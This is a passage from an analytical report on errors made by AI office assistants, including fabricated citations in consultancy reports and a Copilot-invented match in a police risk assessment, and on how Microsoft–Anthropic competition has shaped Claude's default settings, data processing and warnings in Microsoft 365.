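Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. But if removing a source changes nothing, the source wasn't supporting the argument. Rudge made a similar complaint when he said the original claims lacked solid evidence. In November 2025, Fortune reported on fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, for a government client in Canada.

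Three other consultancies had trouble with their own publications in 2026. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and others said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026)). Emailing each organisation before publication would have prevented that. The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes invented material in reports meant to win business for PwC's partners in the Middle East. In November, critics accused Accenture of publishing research with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026)). PwC's and KPMG's reports were marketing, so no client was owed a refund, and they mainly harmed the firms' reputations and the organisations they misdescribed. Nobody has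 established that an office assistant was involved in any of the three cases.

Copilot was the source of an error in a police report. In October 2025, West Midlands Police sent Birmingham's safety advisory group a written risk assessment for a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. It mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee had traced the claim to a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable had told inspectors and MPs that the force hadn't used AI, but later admitted that it had.

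Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* attributes the ban on Maccabi's fans to the error, but the dates make this doubtful. The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, after a briefing that didn't mention the invented match. The match appeared in the written report of 24 October, when the group was due to reconsider. However, Cooke thought the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, so the error could have influenced the decision indirectly.

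Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only this one to AI. For example, the report also claimed that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers at an earlier Maccabi match, but they said the number was 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the danger from Maccabi's fans. People were already inclined to believe the report, so a made-up match fitted in easily. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose job was to validate it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member over the ban.

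### Why wrong spreadsheets stay out of the news

In all of these cases, an outsider could check the false statement, because the documents were public or leaked and checking took only a library catalogue or a fixture list. But a spreadsheet usually stays inside the company. If its result reaches the public at all, it appears as a single figure in a report, without the formulas behind it.

The people involved may not notice a loss, either. Suppose the firm in the five-cell example needs a return of 10%, but the typed 110,000 in B3 makes the deal look profitable and it pays the asking price of 109,000. A year later it receives 118,800, as promised. The firm has earned 9% instead of 10%, but nothing has prompted anyone to reopen the workbook. If someone found the mistake, the company would have little reason to announce it, and might not know whether Copilot, Claude or a colleague had typed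 the number.

Nobody can work out an error rate from the number of public cases alone, because that number also depends on how many files people produce and how many of the wrong ones someone discovers and reports. If people produce a million files, a hundred public cases could mean that 1% are wrong and 1% of those become public, or that 10% are wrong and 0.1% of those become public. Many errors can stay hidden until someone checks for them, and in Panko's figures, inspectors who did so found errors in 94% of working spreadsheets.

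### How the workplace evidence compares with the benchmarks

Both the workplace studies and the benchmarks indicate that users judge accuracy poorly. Poeltl and colleagues found that AI-built workbooks contained more wrong answers on harder tasks but looked no worse. Civil servants were mostly satisfied with Copilot's data analysis, but the few whose Excel work was marked scored badly.

They also agree that spreadsheets are difficult for the assistants, but their results are not directly comparable. Copilot's low score in early 2025 and the 16% pass rate on MBABench-2.0 in 2026 come from different software and different tasks. The department's Excel task took people about 20 minutes, whereas some benchmark tasks would take an expert several hours. Copilot also couldn't yet edit workbooks as an agent in early 2025.

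Benchmarks and workplace trials gave different results for documents and slides. Claude Code passed more Word tasks than people did in Park and colleagues' test, and it completed about three-quarters of the slide edits in Kim and colleagues' test. But Copilot's slides for the Department for Business and Trade were much less accurate than the ones people made themselves. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. Another part is that the benchmark tasks mostly specified what to change, while the civil servants had to decide which results to put on the slide and get them right.

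Benchmark and workplace results differ most on time saved. On the Vals AI benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 took about half an hour to build a workbook that would take an expert at least five hours. The workplace studies found savings of minutes a day or a few hours a week. Workers spend most of their day on other tasks, and the benchmark measures only the time until the agent delivers the file, which somebody in an office would still have to check. Fully inspecting a large workbook could use up all the time the agent saved. Workbooks built by people need the same inspection but rarely get it, so the time an agent saves depends largely on how much checking the company was doing before.

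## Competition between Microsoft and Anthropic and its effect on safeguards

Microsoft and Anthropic choose the records, warnings and default settings that employers start with when deciding how carefully staff should check an assistant's work. Both companies have changed these several times since September 2025. Large customers now get better records and firmer promises about their data. But Microsoft has also switched Claude on for many organisations that never asked for it, and Anthropic has dropped a warning about financial judgement from its guide to Claude for Excel. The timing of these changes gives some support both to the view that competition weakens safeguards and to the view that it strengthens them.

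### Investor, supplier, customer and rival

A Bloomberg story carried in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026), said Anthropic's newest office tools intensify its competition with Microsoft and Google, two of its investors.

In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic commits to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as Microsoft delivers it. Microsoft is also a large customer of Anthropic, but The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reports that it is trying to reduce its employees' use of Claude. Microsoft had planned to spend $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology and has reportedly cut that by a third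 (Kanchwala, in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*).

How much Microsoft could lose depends on how office workers use Claude. Those who choose Claude inside Copilot are using a Microsoft product. Those who prefer Anthropic's add-in may not need Copilot, but on Windows the add-in works only with a Microsoft 365 subscription, so Microsoft still sells them the spreadsheet software. Those who move their work to Claude Sheets, Anthropic's own spreadsheet, may eventually need neither Copilot nor Microsoft 365.

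Anthropic relies on Microsoft to distribute its Claude add-ins and keep them working. After the September and October 2026 updates to Microsoft 365 on Windows, some users of the Claude add-in lost their chat history and the reusable instructions they had uploaded. Anthropic says it is working with Microsoft on a fix, and there is no sign that Microsoft caused the fault deliberately. For people whose employer doesn't use Anthropic's compliance tools, the chat history was probably the only easy way to look up what they had asked Claude to do to a workbook.

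### From opt-in to on by default

When Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, an administrator had to switch it on, and doing so meant giving up most of Microsoft's usual protections. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025), Claude processed data outside Microsoft's environments and audit controls. Microsoft's product terms, data protection agreement and promises about data location did not apply, and customers used Claude under Anthropic's terms instead.

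On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, meaning that it handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. Claude in Copilot then came under Microsoft's terms, its data protection agreement and its promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims. On the same day, Microsoft turned Claude on for most commercial customers, but left it off in the UK, the EU and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). European customers who had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again.

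Microsoft later made an exception to keeping Claude off in Europe. In April 2026, it gave European and British administrators a second setting, which covered Claude only in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces a Microsoft notice that this setting would be on from 4 May unless the administrator changed it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the setting is on by default for organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, and older organisations have to look up their default in the notices they received.

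The IT consultancy Everywan points out in *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* that two companies on the same street with the same plan could have different defaults because one signed up in February and the other in April. It also found a sentence in Microsoft's documentation suggesting that Claude is unavailable whenever the general setting is off. Microsoft's notice is probably a better guide than that sentence, because the April setting can be changed only while the general one is off and would have no purpose if the general one overrode it. Claude has therefore probably been on in Excel for some European companies since May. In Word it stayed off by default in Europe, according to Microsoft's *MC1296489* (2026).

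The next change is due on 9 December 2026, when Claude goes on by default in Copilot in the EU, EFTA and UK. As recently as 5 November, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, wrote that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA (Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). Less than ten days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) explained how the change would affect organisations there, depending on their existing setting. Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reported the same change for the UK.

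| Organisation's location and setting | If nobody acts by 9 December | Where Claude processes the data |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries outside Europe, Claude on since January | Stays on | Mainly the US |
| EU or EFTA, no choice made | On for all users | Inside the EU Data Boundary, once Microsoft has moved it |
| EU or EFTA, Claude in Microsoft 365 apps only | On for all users, in all of Copilot | Inside the EU Data Boundary, once Microsoft has moved it |
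| UK, no choice made | On for all users | The US |
| EU, EFTA or UK, Claude explicitly off | Stays off | Not applicable |

The third row is the hardest to defend. Microsoft is retiring the option that limits Claude to the Office programs, and erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) says that organisations using it will move to "All users" unless they choose something else. Some had the narrow setting only because Microsoft gave it to them. Others chose it to keep Claude out of the rest of Copilot, and Microsoft will disregard that choice. Organisations can still limit Claude to certain people, but no longer to certain programs.

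Administrators have had about a month's notice of each change. The first notice came on 8 December 2025, so that month included Christmas. A month is enough for a company with staff who read Microsoft's notices, but a small firm without an IT department may not find out until Claude appears in the menu.

Switching Claude off may also disable some Copilot features. In January, the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft (2026) said that customers would lose no functionality because Claude was an optional extra in Copilot. But according to Microsoft's documentation, some features work only with Anthropic's models. Critique, in which Claude reviews reports drafted by GPT, clearly depends on them.

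### Where Claude processes European and British data

Microsoft has promised to move Claude's processing for customers in the EU and EFTA inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026. The boundary is Microsoft's own commitment to store and process European customers' data within those countries. Until now, a German company's workbook could be stored in Europe while Copilot sent parts of it abroad for Claude to process. Microsoft said that under the spring arrangement, processing happened outside the boundary but no customer data was stored there.

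The move and the new default may not happen on the same day. Microsoft expects to begin the move in early December and has given itself until the end of the year to finish. If it takes that long, some organisations could have Claude switched on for about three weeks while processing still happens outside the boundary. Administrators who can't accept this can switch Claude off before 9 December and turn it back on after the move.

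The boundary doesn't cover every company with a European address either. Everywan notes that Microsoft excludes customers who have bought Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several parts of the world. A multinational that bought it for one foreign subsidiary may therefore be excluded entirely.

The new default applies to UK customers, but the UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and Constantin reports that Anthropic will process their data in the US. Microsoft's contract still covers that processing, and UK organisations may lawfully send many kinds of data abroad. But a council or hospital that has promised to keep records in the UK needs to opt out before 9 December, because doing nothing counts as agreement.

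In June 2026, Directions on Microsoft warned that even with Microsoft's contract in place, Anthropic's status as a subprocessor might not satisfy some companies under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or under their own stricter rules. It expected Microsoft to bring Claude into its European data centres eventually but had no indication of when. Microsoft announced the move about five months later.

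### Models whose data Anthropic keeps

For its most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic insists on keeping a copy of what users send and what Claude returns. Microsoft says that in such cases the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored and processed, which may happen outside the customer's region. These models are off by default everywhere, and the December change doesn't affect them.

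Anthropic keeps most inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, according to Everywan's summary of Microsoft's documentation. If Anthropic's automatic checks flag a possible breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years and the checks' scores for up to seven years. It doesn't train models on the retained data without permission.

Two models in the same Copilot menu can therefore put the same workbook under different contracts. If a finance team asks an ordinary Claude model to rework a confidential forecast, Microsoft is responsible for the data, but if the team picks Fable 5, Anthropic is responsible. An administrator must allow Fable 5 before the user can switch to it, but may have done so months earlier for someone else's experiment. Microsoft's examples are version 5 models, so a company that wants the newer Fable 5.2 should check which terms apply to it.

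In June 2026, within days of the launch of Fable 5, Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model because of the retention rule (Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was offering the same model to business customers at the time. This is less serious than it looks because Microsoft left the model off in Copilot unless customers turn it on, and it publishes the terms. But customers deciding whether to turn the model on may want to know that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use.

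### Claude Sheets and the contest for users

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Sheets, a shared whiteboard and a data dashboard tool. Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% during the day and closed 2.2% down, according to 凤凰网's *微软股价跳水，Anthropic上市前夕推出AI办公套件* (2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) attributed the fall to investors weighing a new challenge to one of Microsoft's largest businesses.

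Investors were reacting to what Sheets might become. Anthropic's product lead, Nicholas Lin, called the current version quite basic and said it wasn't meant for complicated work such as financial modelling. He recommended Anthropic's add-ins for existing spreadsheet programs for that kind of work.

The following week, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported internal Microsoft data showing that use of Claude's features inside the Office programs had stalled. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that finding because its investors had just become alarmed, but the finding could still be correct, and Microsoft is in a good position to see what people do inside Office. However, data on activity inside Office doesn't count people who have moved their work to Claude's own app, which is the loss that investors were worried about. A gain for Copilot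 also isn't always a loss for Anthropic, since Copilot's users may be running Claude.

### The argument that rivalry weakens safeguards

A company that fears losing customers to a rival has a reason to release features before the controls are ready. The clearest example is the September 2025 launch of Claude in Copilot. Microsoft had spent more than two years building security and compliance controls for Copilot, but few of them applied to Claude. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, a writer who liked Claude's results said the feature seemed "rushed out" and complained about the lack of audit detail when Researcher used Claude.

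The second part of the argument concerns default settings. Each extra user makes a product look more successful, and the easiest way to gain users is to switch the product on for people who haven't decided whether to use it. Microsoft has now done this, or scheduled it, three times. On this view, the month's notice protects Microsoft more than the customer, because Microsoft can say that anyone who objected could have opted out.

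When two companies share a product, there can also be problems that neither has to fix. Anthropic's guide describes one involving Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft security tool that gives administrators powerful roles only when they need them. The page for deploying the Claude add-in doesn't recognise these temporary roles, so the deployment fails. Anthropic calls this a known Microsoft issue and suggests using an account that holds the role permanently. This gets the add-in installed, but it relies on the kind of permanent administrator account that Privileged Identity Management was designed to reduce.

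Anthropic's finances add to the pressure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills are fixed. This makes it hard to delay a feature that keeps customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow the development of advanced AI unless the whole industry does. If a company founded with safety as its stated purpose feels unable to slow that work alone, it seems unlikely to hold back an Excel feature for long.

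This argument is strongest on default settings, where the record is clear, and weaker on the claim that Microsoft acted in haste. The September 2025 launch was opt-in and covered only Researcher and the tool for building agents. Microsoft also told customers unusually bluntly which protections they would lose, so it is unlikely that it was trying to hide the risks.

### The argument that rivalry strengthens them

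Businesses that can choose between assistants can insist on the controls they need. A bank won't adopt a product if its auditors can't find out what the product did, and a public body may not be allowed to. If only one of Microsoft and Anthropic offers the records a customer needs, the other loses the sale. Kahn's point about customers who can leave at any time supports this view just as well, because the threat of leaving gives them leverage.

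Microsoft responded to at least some complaints. The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* reports that in the summer of 2025, customers complained to Microsoft that Copilot was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna took the matter to Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Microsoft's Excel agent and the first Claude models in Copilot arrived that September. Microsoft also responded to the complaint about contracts. It brought Claude under its own terms 15 weeks after Claude first appeared in Copilot, and made the promise about European processing ten months after that.

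Lamanna presented the European move as a response to customers, who would "no longer need to choose" between Claude and Microsoft's data commitments. He was selling the product, but his explanation is plausible because organisations that have to keep their data in Europe couldn't use Claude in Copilot before. The move therefore opens a market as well as adding a safeguard.

Accuracy fits this argument less well. If buyers demanded accuracy as firmly as they demand records, the vendors would have good reason to publish and compare error rates. Microsoft published one score for its Excel agent in September 2025, and none of the demanding spreadsheet tests from 2026 includes Copilot. The products have improved a great deal, but buyers still can't compare how often each one gets a workbook wrong. Perhaps buyers find it easier to ask for an audit log, which a vendor either has or doesn't, than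 for a level of accuracy that neither side knows how to measure.

### How the warnings and controls have changed

Anthropic has published several versions of the guide to its Excel add-in. The table compares *Claude for Excel* (October 2025), *Claude in Excel* (March 2026) and the version current in December 2026 to show what the company added and removed.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
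|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Beta with a waiting list | Beta on all paid plans | General release |
| Advises against replacing users' financial judgement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises against client work without human review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises against audit-critical calculations without verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises against highly sensitive data without proper controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
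| Warning before Claude overwrites data | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Sessions in the Compliance API | Not mentioned | No | Yes, for Enterprise customers |
| Sessions in the Enterprise audit log | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Blocking by sensitivity label | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for Enterprise customers |

The three remaining warnings each have a condition attached, but the missing one, which advised against "replacing users' financial judgment and expertise", had none. It was also the only item on the list about who should make the decision rather than who should check the figures.

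Competition could explain why Anthropic removed the warning about financial judgement, since financial analysts are an obvious market for an Excel add-in and the warning doesn't help to sell to them. But Anthropic's guide to Claude for Word still says that Claude should not replace legal or financial judgement, and a company removing awkward warnings for commercial reasons would probably have removed that one too. The March list was also labelled as applying to a beta feature, so somebody may simply have edited it for the general release. The current guide still tells users to check Claude's work against their own judgement. Anthropic hasn't explained the change.

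The added controls are easier to interpret than the deleted warning because they do more. The Compliance API can show an administrator what Claude typed into a cell, and label blocking can keep Claude out of a confidential file. Few users will have read the warning, and it never stopped Claude from doing anything. The December product is therefore safer than the March one for a company on the Enterprise plan, but not for Pro users, who lost the warning and got neither control.

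Microsoft, by contrast, has changed its warnings less than its settings. It still advises against using Copilot in Excel for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, and it kept its blunt warning about the =COPILOT() function until it withdrew the function. Its contract terms for Claude have improved since September 2025, and the EU move should fix the biggest remaining gap. Over the same period, Microsoft has made Claude the default for more customers, and it is about to remove one way of restricting Claude's use.

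Some of Microsoft's looser settings, such as "flex routing", are unrelated to Claude. Microsoft introduced flex routing in April 2026. It allows Copilot data to leave the EU and was on by default for some customers. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, Microsoft told a Dutch news site that large companies, schools and public bodies might have to opt in instead.

### Why the dates don't settle the cause

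Most of these changes would look much the same if competition had played no part. Products gain controls as they mature, and even a company with no rivals would have had to add audit records before banks could use its software. The date of the European move may reflect when servers became available, since Microsoft said in its notice about the April setting that Claude's availability depended on Anthropic's capacity.

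If the changes are evidence of rivalry, it is also unclear which rivalry. Rivalry with Anthropic can't easily explain why Microsoft turns Claude on by default, since doing so gives a competitor millions of potential users. A better explanation is that both companies gain when Copilot offers more models, and that Microsoft wants Copilot to compete with other companies' assistants, of which Claude is only one.

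Comparing customers who faced the same change on the same date is more informative than listing the changes in date order. The December default applies to both the UK and the EU, and Microsoft presumably faces much the same competitors in each, but only EU customers get local processing. Competition can't explain that difference, which more likely comes from the EU's stricter customers, its data protection rules and Microsoft's existing commitment to the EU Data Boundary.

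Larger customers also seem to get stronger safeguards. Anthropic gives its compliance records and label blocking to Enterprise customers, and leaves the setting that lets Claude edit several open files on by default only for individual subscribers. Microsoft has said that large companies and public bodies might get the more cautious default for flex routing. These differences fit the idea that buyers' demands drive safeguards, because the buyers with the most bargaining power get the most protection. They aren't conclusive, since large organisations also have more legal duties and have administrators to run the controls. But if buyers' demands do drive safeguards, competition will do little to protect a sole trader who uses Claude to price a deal and has nobody to negotiate on their behalf.

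Better evidence would come from inside the companies or from their customers. Records of lost sales could show whether a bank turned down Claude for Excel because it lacked audit records, and whether Anthropic then added them. Internal messages could show whether a manager released a feature early because a rival was about to. Lawsuits and investigations sometimes make such documents public, but the public evidence on Copilot and Claude in Office includes none.
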